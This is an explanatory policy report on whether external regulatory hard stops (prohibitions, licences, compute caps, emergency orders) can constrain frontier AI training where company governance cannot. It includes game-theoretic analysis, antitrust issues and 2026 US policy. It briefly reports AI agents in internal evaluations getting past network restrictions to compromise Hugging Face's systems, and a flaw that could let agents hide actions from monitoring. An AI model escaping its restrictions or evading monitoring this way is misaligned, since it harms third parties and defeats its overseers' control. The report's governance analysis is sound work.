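# Can external regulatory hard stops constrain frontier AI training where company governance cannot?

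## What a hard stop is and which training decisions it would govern

A frontier model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) model at or near the highest capability of its time. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Their leaders mostly decide for themselves when to begin training a model, how far to take it and whether to halt. The question is whether the most serious of these decisions need a hard stop, which is a limit set from outside the company that its leaders cannot waive.

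People who raise the question are worried about large harms, such as AI help with biological weapons, attacks on critical computer systems, or AI systems operating outside anyone's control. Judging whether a hard stop could prevent any of these requires knowing which decisions a company makes while developing a model and which of those are irreversible.

### The decisions in the life of a model

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training is the computation that adjusts them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into stages that overlap and repeat, from collecting data to updating a model already in use.

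Before training begins, senior executives and research leaders decide how much computing power to commit, what data to use and how much to spend. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A refusal at this stage prevents the most because no model exists yet, but money already committed is hard to take back. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the news outlet The Information that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them reaching years ahead. A company with such commitments can use its chips for other work if an authority refuses one run, but it has a strong reason to want the run.

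In pretraining, the next stage, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound and becomes a "base model" with broad knowledge. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Company leaders authorise the start, and the research staff who watch the run decide each day whether to continue. Halting is technically easy, because developers regularly save copies of the weights and can resume from the latest one. But someone could steal those copies, which would be the first event in this process that nobody could undo. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Frontier AI Regulation* that a thief can take a model before its developer releases it.

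The base model then goes through further training, much of it reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts it according to its scores. Many of these tasks involve tools, so the model runs code, searches the web or operates other programs on real computers while it is still learning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) ranks the company's frontier RL runs, together with internal use of its frontier models, as its highest-risk work, because they can combine advanced capabilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. Research and security managers decide how large a run to attempt and which systems the model may access. They can replace a badly trained model with an earlier copy, but this would not undo an intrusion into somebody else's computers.

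Time is short at this stage. Under the monitoring rules OpenAI described in August 2026, the most serious alerts go to its safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An outside authority that needed two weeks to issue an order would be of little use in such an event, though it could still keep the next run from starting. This stage also matters more than it used to. Bengio and colleagues found that capability gains increasingly come from work after pretraining, so a stop that covered only pretraining would miss a growing share of what makes a model powerful.

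Developers alternate between training and testing until a model meets their specifications. Along the way, safety staff and executives must decide, often without certainty, whether the model has crossed a line that calls for stronger safeguards. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. The company did not conclude that Astra met its threshold until 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Meeting the threshold meant that, with suitable tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Whoever has the power to stop work must decide what happens to it during such a period of uncertainty, which here lasted three and a half weeks. OpenAI chose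 to pause the internal activities that fell short of its stricter security requirements.

Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, often begins before any release. Research managers and executives decide which employees and automated agents get access. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders see particularly little of this stage. A model in internal use can write code, run experiments and produce training data for its successors. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems with little or no human input. Withdrawing a model does not undo the work it has already done. Some of its abilities can also outlast it if developers have trained a weaker model on its outputs, a technique called distillation.

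Release is the decision the public sees. Executives make it, usually on the advice of safety staff. A company that runs a model on its own servers can later cut off access, but once it publishes the weights for download, nobody can recall the copies.

### The four parts of a hard stop

A hard stop needs a trigger, an authority that orders it, a means of carrying out the order and a rule for lifting it. If any of these is missing, the decision tends to return to the company.

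The trigger is the observable condition that activates the stop. It might be a planned run above a stated amount of training compute (the total arithmetic used in training, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP), a test result, or an agent found outside its test environment. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare it with the rule by which stock exchanges suspend trading when prices move past a preset level, so that nobody has to invent a rule during a panic. Whether anyone can define a good trigger for AI is a separate and harder question.

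The authority decides whether the condition for a stop has been met and, if so, gives the order. It could be a regulator, a court, a minister or an independent body with legal powers, as long as the company can neither overrule nor dismiss it. Such an authority is the hardest part of a hard stop to create through a voluntary arrangement. Rosenbacke and colleagues would begin with a contract that lets an outside supervisor halt a short list of actions: starting a run above a compute threshold, releasing a model above a capability level, or letting agents operate outside an isolated computing environment. They concede that a company facing a stop over a decision worth years of work could withdraw from the contract or move the work elsewhere. The arrangement falls short of a hard stop as long as the company can do this, and they expect that only legislation will make it last.

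An order also has to be enforced on the hardware used for training. Some developers rent that hardware, so an authority could address the rental provider as well as the developer. Where the developer owns the data centre, enforcement would depend on inspectors and on penalties that its managers take seriously. According to Bengio and colleagues, methods for spreading training across several sites have made many projects less dependent on large central facilities, which gives an enforcer more places to monitor.

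The rule for lifting a hard stop sets who may end it, on what evidence and after how long. Without one, an emergency measure can become a lasting ban that nobody voted for, or lapse as soon as attention moves on. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend, a fast right of appeal, and a published record of every override with a name and a reason. Companies can also have lifting rules. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in August 2026 that work would stay halted until the training runs met the company's requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. That rule is clear, but OpenAI both wrote it and judges whether its own runs satisfy it.

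### Four forms

Hard stops come in four forms, which differ mainly in what a company may do before any official has acted.

| Form | What it does | Position before an official acts | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Forbids a defined activity to everyone | Forbidden | Lawmakers change the rule |
| Licence | Forbids an activity until an authority permits it | Forbidden | The authority grants the application |
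| Cap | Sets a ceiling on a quantity, such as training compute | Allowed below the ceiling, forbidden above it | The authority raises or removes the ceiling |
| Emergency order | Halts or restricts an activity already under way | Allowed | The order expires, or an authority or court withdraws it |

The third column matters when a regulator is slow or unsure, because the company must then wait under a licence but can continue the run under a system of emergency orders. A licence therefore suits the planning stage, when waiting costs little besides money, while an emergency order suits an RL run that has begun to go wrong. A cap fits pretraining best, because developers can estimate the computation before they start. A prohibition suits activities that lawmakers want nobody to undertake, and recursive self-improvement is the obvious candidate. A government could also combine these forms, for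 example by setting a cap and requiring a licence for runs above it.

Licensing has the most developed literature of the four. Anderljung and colleagues distinguished a licence to deploy a model widely, which resembles the approval of a new medicine, from a licence to develop one. Development licences are rarer, but they found precedents in the United States. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before testing. Most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens or toxins must register with the government, follow handling rules and submit to inspection. A licence to develop a frontier model could similarly require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. The applicant might also file a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the activity is acceptably safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats both developing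 and deploying a system as decisions a developer should be able to justify in this way. Anderljung and colleagues wanted licensing only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and warned that premature rules could burden safety research as well as other work.

Most regulation of AI companies uses instruments other than hard stops. A disclosure duty obliges a company to report what it is doing, an audit lets outsiders check the work, and a fine makes breaking a rule more expensive. A company subject to all three can still go ahead with a training run. Anderljung and colleagues point out that a penalty follows a breach, whereas a licence comes before the act. A huge fine may deter a run more surely than a ban that nobody enforces, but it leaves the company to decide whether the run is worth the penalty.

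A case from October 2026 shows that auditors can examine an AI company's systems and publish what they find without being able to stop its training. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI replied that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators had not verified the fixes and that OpenAI had already resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October. Rosenbacke and colleagues could find no leading AI company that had described who outside the company could impose a stop.

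### Internal governance, and why blocking release is not enough

A company's internal governance consists of the people, bodies and written policies that determine whether training, internal use or release goes ahead. Executives make most of the decisions, and a board of directors oversees them, sometimes through a safety committee. Specialist staff test the models and recommend safeguards. They all work from the safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities or risks call for safeguards, delay or a pause.

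Company frameworks differ in whether they set conditions for halting development, deployment, or both. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) compared twelve companies' frameworks and found conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight. Amazon, xAI and Naver covered only deployment, Magic and NVIDIA covered only development, and Cohere had neither condition. Meta, whose framework is among the plainer ones, commits to stopping development if a model reaches the framework's critical risk threshold and the risk cannot be mitigated.

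OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards under its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI may not release a model rated "High" to users until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. It must also have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risks of development itself only if the model reaches the next level, "Critical", whether or not it plans to release the model. A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, bars deployment when the remaining risk is too high but contains no matching rule for halting a training run. Under this framework's amendment process, senior officers propose changes, the legal department oversees the process, and material changes go before a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. OpenAI then publishes the material changes, with its reasons, within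 30 days. No step requires consent from anyone outside OpenAI, although some laws now attach duties to such frameworks.

A regulator with power only over releases would leave the same gap. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A regulator with complete authority over OpenAI's releases could have kept a product from customers, but an order against release would not have stopped these agents, because they were running inside OpenAI's own research systems.

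## The case for external hard stops

Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its training and tests, yet OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Supporters of hard stops start from cases like this, in which one company takes a decision and somebody else bears the damage. Their argument has four premises:

1. Much of the harm from a dangerous training decision would fall on people outside the company.
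2. A company that pauses alone loses ground to rivals that continue.
3. A rule that a company can rewrite does not bind that company.
4. Some steps in developing a model are impossible to reverse.

If these claims are true, a company has reason to take risks at other people's expense, nobody can count on its own rules to restrain it, and a penalty after the event may come too late. Supporters conclude that someone outside the company must be able to forbid a risky step before the company takes it.

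The harm to outsiders can only be forecast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He conceded that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and cost little. His figure is a guess, but outsiders who own the hijacked computers would bear most of the cost whatever its size. Lawsuits could shift part of that cost to the company responsible, but they work less well for very large harms, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns and the victims must first prove who caused the damage.

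Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a company that paused alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. The claim about safety is slightly overstated, because a company that pauses at least avoids causing an accident of its own and leaves its rivals less to copy. Still, its directors would find it hard to justify a large and certain loss for a small reduction in the total danger.

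The premise about rewritable rules concerns precommitment, which means giving up an option now because one expects to misuse it later. A driver precommits by handing over the car keys before the first drink. A company writes its safety framework at a calm moment, but it can still amend the rules when a model is nearly finished and a rival is about to release one. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to pause. Such rules have some force, because staff may resign and customers may leave when a company abandons them, but they restrain the company only as far as breaking them hurts it. Amodei has himself warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

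The timing of a stop matters because some steps cannot be reversed. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argues that checks after the event do not work when a single failure is both irreversible and unacceptable. Recognising a failure also takes time. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. The engineers had full access to their own systems, so a regulator waiting for proof of harm would probably have taken longer.

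### Why each company continues

A simple game shows how two companies can both take a risk that both would rather avoid. Suppose companies A and B are each about to start a training run that they do not fully trust. Each can pause until its safeguards improve, or continue. The numbers below represent what each outcome is worth to each company, taking into account profit, reputation and its leaders' fear of an accident, with A's number first.

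| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If company B pauses, company A gets 3 points by pausing too and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 1 by pausing and 2 by continuing. So A does better by one point if it continues, whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both therefore continue and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise even when neither company is reckless or badly informed, and exchanging promises does not solve it, because each company would gain a point by breaking its promise.

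Now suppose that an authority forbids the run and imposes a sanction worth F on any company that continues. The authority does not catch every breach, so the sanction arrives with probability p, and on average continuing costs p × F. If B pauses, A compares 3 for pausing with 4 − pF for continuing. If B continues, A compares 1 with 2 − pF. In both cases pausing is better only if pF is greater than 1. Writing g for whatever a company gains by continuing, the general condition is:

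p × F > g

A penalty deters a breach only if its size multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds what the company gains from the breach. A smaller penalty takes money from the company without changing its choice. If a lead over rivals is worth $10 billion and the authority catches one breach in five, the penalty must exceed $50 billion. If it catches nine in ten, a little over $11 billion is enough. Inspectors therefore matter as much as the size of the fines. No company can pay more than it has, so when detection is poor, even the largest possible fine may be too small. Loss of a licence or prison for managers would raise the penalty in ways that a rich company cannot budget for. An authority that can cut off the computing hardware does not need to rely on deterrence, because it can stop the training directly.

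Companies face this choice repeatedly, which can help sustain a pause. Suppose A pauses as long as B does, but continues in every later round if B ever breaks the arrangement. B then gets 3 in every round if it keeps pausing, or 4 in the round when it breaks the arrangement and 2 in every round after that. With these numbers, B does at least as well by pausing if it gives each round at least half the weight of the one before. But A has to notice the breach and have a later round in which to respond. If recursive self-improvement turned a short lead into a permanent one, the first breach might settle the contest.

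The table shows outcomes only for the two companies. Adding the public's losses when a company continues would not change those outcomes, so it would not change what the companies do. If both companies most preferred that both continue, they would face no dilemma and have no reason to make an agreement, but the public might still want a pause. Harm to the public is therefore a reason for an external limit even where there is no race.

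### When mutual promises would be enough

The result depends on the payoffs. Suppose the leaders of both companies are so afraid of losing control of a model that they would rather pause together than be alone in the lead. Pausing together is then worth 4 to each, and continuing alone is worth 3. The other payoffs stay the same.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
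| **A continues** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to pause, it now prefers to pause too, because 4 is better than 3. If A expects B to continue, it still continues, because 2 is better than 1. This is an assurance game, in which both companies want a joint pause and each continues only if it doubts that the other will pause.

Let q be the probability A assigns to B pausing. Pausing is worth 4q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 3q to A, and continuing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q, so pausing is better when q is greater than one half. Nobody needs to threaten a sanction in this case. A may need only a trusted evaluator inside B who can confirm that the run is on hold, and B needs the same from A.

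A voluntary pause is harder to sustain when more companies are involved. If a company has five rivals and each independently keeps its promise with probability 0.8, the chance that all five do so is only about one in three. A single company determined to win whatever the consequences can undo the pause for the rest. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that stops on training and release should take effect only once a set number of companies have signed, like a treaty that needs enough countries to ratify it. This would spare the first signatory from pausing alone, but it would not constrain a company that never signs.

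### What companies and their employees have asked for

In July 2026, more than 1,000 people at frontier companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which was the year's first large-scale public call for government help with the pace of development. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as AI Futures Project quotes it. The newsletter The AI Daily Brief counted over 1,100 signatories, including Amodei and several chief scientists and company founders. Because the letter asked for the means to slow down, it is evidence of support for preparing a stop more than for using one. Critics found it odd that an industry would ask Washington to halt work it could halt itself. One answer, from the two games, is that people who would welcome a joint pause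 may still see no point in pausing alone.

On 12 September Amodei took up the letter's phrase in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps to slow the rate at which the industry improves its models, so that safety work could catch up. First, frontier companies would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and Anthropic immediately committed to this. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. He stressed that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

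Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and made the same commitment on evaluators. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed versions of the plan within hours. They supported a slower pace and closer scrutiny, but none of them gave an outsider the power to stop a training run. Amodei did say that regulating all US frontier companies would be the most effective method, because it would reach those unwilling to cooperate. His statement appears in *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, a hostile column in The American Conservative that presents it as evidence of self-interest.

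By the end of November he was asking for something much closer to a hard stop. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. He set out five principles for legislation, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarised:

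- Companies would assess risks when they begin training or internally using a new frontier model as well as when they release it, and would disclose serious incidents.
- A government body or an approved third party would test models and audit companies. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities could block its release, its further training or its internal use under a clear procedure.
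- Independent evaluators would have access close to an employee's.
- A company would wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the responsible authority could extend the wait.
- The authorities could block training or deployment when a model reached a given level of capability without safeguards to match.

These remain proposals. Amodei rejected a general halt to AI development as neither practical nor desirable. This is consistent with the rest of his list, because the power he described would stop a particular company with a particular model rather than everyone. The waiting period is the closest to a fixed prohibition, because it would apply even if no official had found a problem.

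Anthropic is trying out its own 14-day wait, less than a quarter of the legal minimum that Amodei wants. He called the trial a first step, so the gap may narrow. But the gap is also what one would expect from a company that would accept a longer wait only if its rivals had to wait too.

The leaders' statements that progress is too fast and that they would like to slow down together fit an assurance game, but they are weak evidence that the companies are in one. In both tables each company is better off when its rival pauses, so a company that secretly planned to continue would also have reason to praise a joint pause. Support for regulation does not show which game they are in either, because in both games each company is better off under an enforced pause than in a race. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's concern had not led him to delay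 Anthropic's stock market listing. However, Anthropic later delayed a pretraining run by at least six weeks without waiting for anyone, which suggests that a short pause harms a company less than the tables assume.

How a company behaves once it knows that its rivals have stopped would show whether it is in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, but no frontier company has yet faced that situation. This uncertainty gives supporters of hard stops a good reason to plan for the prisoner's dilemma, the worse of the two. A sanction large enough to keep companies to a pause in that game would also do so in the assurance game, while promises that are enough among willing companies would fail if one of them preferred to keep training while the others paused.

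### The antitrust obstacle

American competition law makes it risky for AI companies to agree privately to pause together, even if they want to. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies from the law firm Holland & Knight, says a court could see a joint slowdown as a deal to restrict output or hold back innovation. An existing statute on cooperative research gives only partial protection. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reported that four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, basing their complaint on the companies' public statements about slowing down. The suit does not prove that an unlawful agreement existed, but it shows how quickly even endorsing a slowdown can lead to litigation.

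Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and said the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". But Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Several antitrust experts agreed that existing doctrine leaves room for cooperation against catastrophic risks, and the authorities had said earlier that competitors may share information about cybersecurity.

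Much of this disagreement is about what kind of cooperation the companies would undertake. If one company tells a rival about a security flaw, both remain free to train what they like, but a mutual promise to hold back a training run limits what customers can buy, which is the kind of agreement antitrust law exists to prevent. So the legally safest cooperation does the least to change a company's choice between pausing and continuing.

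People close to the Trump administration responded coldly. On 13 September David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wished and to stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprinted his post, in which he accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law so that they could "form a cartel". The post was a public rebuff by a presidential adviser, not a legal ruling. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, gave his personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies seeking both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. The companies' approaches to Congress and regulators in October drew a similar reply, with the administration describing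 their request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

Sacks also argued that the two companies are so far ahead of everyone else that they can slow down safely. He said they would also benefit from slowing down, because they face huge liability for accidents and customers dislike models that behave unpredictably. If he is right, g in the game is zero or less, and the companies need neither a waiver nor a regulator. But a lead over the rest of the industry does not protect either company from the other. Sacks seemed to accept this when he wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for the two companies to "agree not to build it". That would be an agreement between competitors, and he had just rejected the waiver that might have protected it.

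A statute would avoid the problem, because companies that separately obey the same legal rule have made no agreement with one another.

### From a contract to a law

Rosenbacke and colleagues' main argument supports legislation for a different reason. They define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it while stopping can still change the outcome. They believe people are gradually giving up this ability through repeated delegation, in organisations where nobody is in a position to say no. They want every company to say publicly who inside it can stop a training run, what an outsider who disagrees can do, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it.

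For now they ask only for publication, which a company can do alone without losing much ground to competitors. The contract with an outside supervisor would come next, but a law would have to follow, because a contract is weakest when a stop is most needed. This follows from the condition on p, F and g. A company signs when a stop is hypothetical, and the contract fixes the penalty for walking away, but the gain from walking away grows with the value of the model. A penalty that looked severe at signing could look trivial beside a training run that promised to put the company years ahead.

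Amodei had cited bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee, as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervision works for three reasons: the bank does not pay the supervisor, both sides know in advance how a question can turn into a warning and then an order, and the supervisor can ultimately act, for instance by freezing a product or blocking a dividend. None of these holds for an embedded evaluator with a right to publish. Karpf similarly objects that bank regulators are effective only because serious government penalties back them.

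Banking history also offers some support for starting with a contract. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks that settled payments among themselves, examined its members when rumours spread and suspended or expelled those that failed. Statute later took over this work. The comparison is weakened by the fact that AI companies don't depend on membership in a similar association, as banks did. Rosenbacke and colleagues would create the missing pressure by having investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers require supervision as a condition of doing business. They expect this to constrain willing companies but not the others.

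Some supporters of binding rules would start by regulating only releases. The government would set a safety standard, an independent auditor would check each new model against it, and a regulator could block the release of any model that falls short. Companies would need evidence of safety to gain approval, so they would have a direct financial reason to fund safety research. The rule could be limited to the ten or twelve largest developers, and applying it would train the auditors that any stricter system would need. But it would not cover anything that happens before release, and even people who favour starting here accept that a system capable of recursive self-improvement is already dangerous during training.

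AI Futures Project sets out options for restricting training and internal use directly. The simplest is a temporary pause, enforced by making companies devote all their computing power to serving outside customers. A milder version would reserve perhaps 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for published safety research, leaving little for building stronger models. Both would let companies keep earning money from their chips, so stopping would cost them less and smaller penalties would be enough to make them comply. The group also considers barring models from helping with AI research until nine months after they finish training.

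The group prefers a design that would set a maximum level of risk and have independent assessors, with access to each company, judge whether the company stayed below it. This would reward a company for making its work safer, whereas a limit on computing power treats careful and careless companies alike. But the group admits that an incompetent or hostile government could more easily misuse a limit based on judgement.

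## Two cases against a fixed stop

People who oppose hard stops disagree about what to have instead. One group would let the company decide whether to halt training. The other wants outsiders to examine the company's work and would let an authority step in when a particular case warrants it, but objects to fixing the stopping point in advance.

### Leaving the decision with the company

A company's researchers know what a training run is for, see the results as they arrive and can read the records of what the model did. A regulator learns this later, often from the company's summary. The raw evidence is also hard to interpret. If a model suddenly does well on a hacking test, it may have become more dangerous, or the answers may have been in its training data. The people who assembled the data can best tell which.

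Companies can also act quickly. Few government departments could match OpenAI's 30-minute limit for dealing with its most serious alerts. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls it "very unlikely" that officials could use a shutdown power immediately to deal with a cyber intrusion. He was commenting on the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to limit or disable a system.

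Fixed rules also go out of date. R&D World (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading company's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. At those rates, a rule that took a year to write would have been two releases behind in 2023 and about seven behind in 2026. Counting releases exaggerates the problem, since some are small updates, but a regulator could still finish a rule about pretraining just as the main gains moved to later stages of training.

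Delaying a model can also do harm. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 partners restricted access to Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws. Mozilla used it to fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the Firefox browser, and across all the partners it found more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws, according to R&D World. If an authority had held up the model's training for six months, many of those flaws might have stayed open for six months longer. The case also suggests that a company can find a middle course between shelving a model and selling it to everyone. But Mythos could also write working attacks on the flaws it found, so its theft or escape would have been dangerous.

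Thierer also objects that a legal minimum changes how companies think about risk. He expects them to meet the government's requirements and go no further, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". Reason makes a comparison with drones, blaming years of approvals and paperwork for the lack of an American commercial drone industry. This kind of loss is easy to overlook because the products were never built.

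### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump has refused to slow AI development, mainly because he wants to stay ahead of China. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, he has said, "Whoever wins AI wins." His administration has relied largely on voluntary arrangements. In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

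On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review before release. He had nearly issued it in May, but the administration withdrew it for fear it would be a "blocker" to innovation. The final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026).

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes the review in three steps. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of the model's cyber capabilities. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose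 those partners.

Officials could therefore learn about a dangerous model while it was still in training, but only if its developer approached them. The tests measure cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous only because it could help make a biological weapon might not qualify. The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance for developing or releasing models. Officials who objected to what a review revealed would have to persuade the company or use another law, as the government did ten days later when it applied export controls to two Anthropic models.

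Outsiders can see little of how the review works. Slaughter and May note that a classified threshold may leave even developers unsure where it lies. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups was still asking Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The one-page document contains four commitments, quoted in full in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The companies and the administration set dates for the commitments at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

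| What each company promised | Date set in December |
|---|---|
| Controls that monitor its models in training and deployment, and keep them from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team to check that the controls work and that problems are fixed | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
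| An independent board committee to receive the reports and see that problems are fixed | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The Accord explicitly covers training, while the June order covers it only at the developer's invitation. But the companies promised to find and fix problems, not to halt a run in the meantime, and they gave no outsider the power to make them halt one.

A company that breaks the Accord faces no legal penalty under it. Trump called it "morally binding", and Business Standard notes that it creates no statutory duty, names no common auditor and sets no single testing method. The other signatories could criticise an offender. A company that had told customers or investors it was complying might also face a claim for misleading them, but the claim would be over the false statement and would not restrict the training.

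Another weakness is that each company is to hire its auditor a month before the minimum standards are due, and those standards are internal. The signatories will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). An auditor could therefore find full compliance with a company's own rules without checking whether those rules were strict enough.

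Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concluded that the United States would stick with self-regulation. That may change. The Accord says it "may make sense" to turn its commitments into law. In October the White House's AI task force began a 120-day programme, which should end in mid-February 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force had commissioned the president's science advisers to write a report that will cover "model control and accountability".

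### How supporters of hard stops reply

Supporters of hard stops can accept that the company knows the most and acts fastest. A hard stop prevents the company from continuing past a limit, but leaves it free to halt earlier. OpenAI's staff could still pause a run within 30 minutes if a regulator also had the power to stop it. The company's speed is a good reason to let it stop runs, but not to make it the only one that can.

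Relying on the company's knowledge creates a conflict of interest, because the people who understand a run best usually work for the organisation that gains most if it continues. A law that makes them share their evidence would not remove that conflict. OpenAI's knowledge also helped it less in 2026 than the argument would predict, since its engineers took about two months to understand their agents' unauthorised traffic.

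*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, claims that a cap on computing power would halt only the most dangerous work and leave 99 per cent of AI development alone. Even if the figure is right, the cap could still delay much of the benefit of AI, because the other 1 per cent would include the most capable models.

A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee gave a better answer, in evidence published on openparliament.ca. The witness said that building an off-switch means having the technical, institutional and legal ability to stop, and does not shut down all AI development. This argument works well for emergency orders, which place little burden on companies until somebody issues one, but not for a cap or a licence, which would slow companies down from the first day.

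Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that Washington's refusal to act leaves the states with a political opening and a moral duty to protect their citizens, unless Congress acts.

Two factual questions remain. The first is whether companies reliably stop when their own evidence is alarming. If they do, an outside power to stop them would add little, and the best test is how they behave under pressure. The second question, how much is lost through delay, is harder to settle. Mythos shows that the loss can be large, but a two-week stop would have very different effects from a two-year stop, and opponents often argue as if every stop would last years.

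### Oversight without a fixed line

The second group of opponents agrees that companies should not supervise themselves. They want companies to disclose risks and incidents, independent experts to verify those disclosures, and an authority to issue narrow orders that a court can review. Such an order would still be a hard stop if the company could not waive it. These opponents object to a trigger chosen in advance, because whoever writes it has to guess which training runs will be dangerous.

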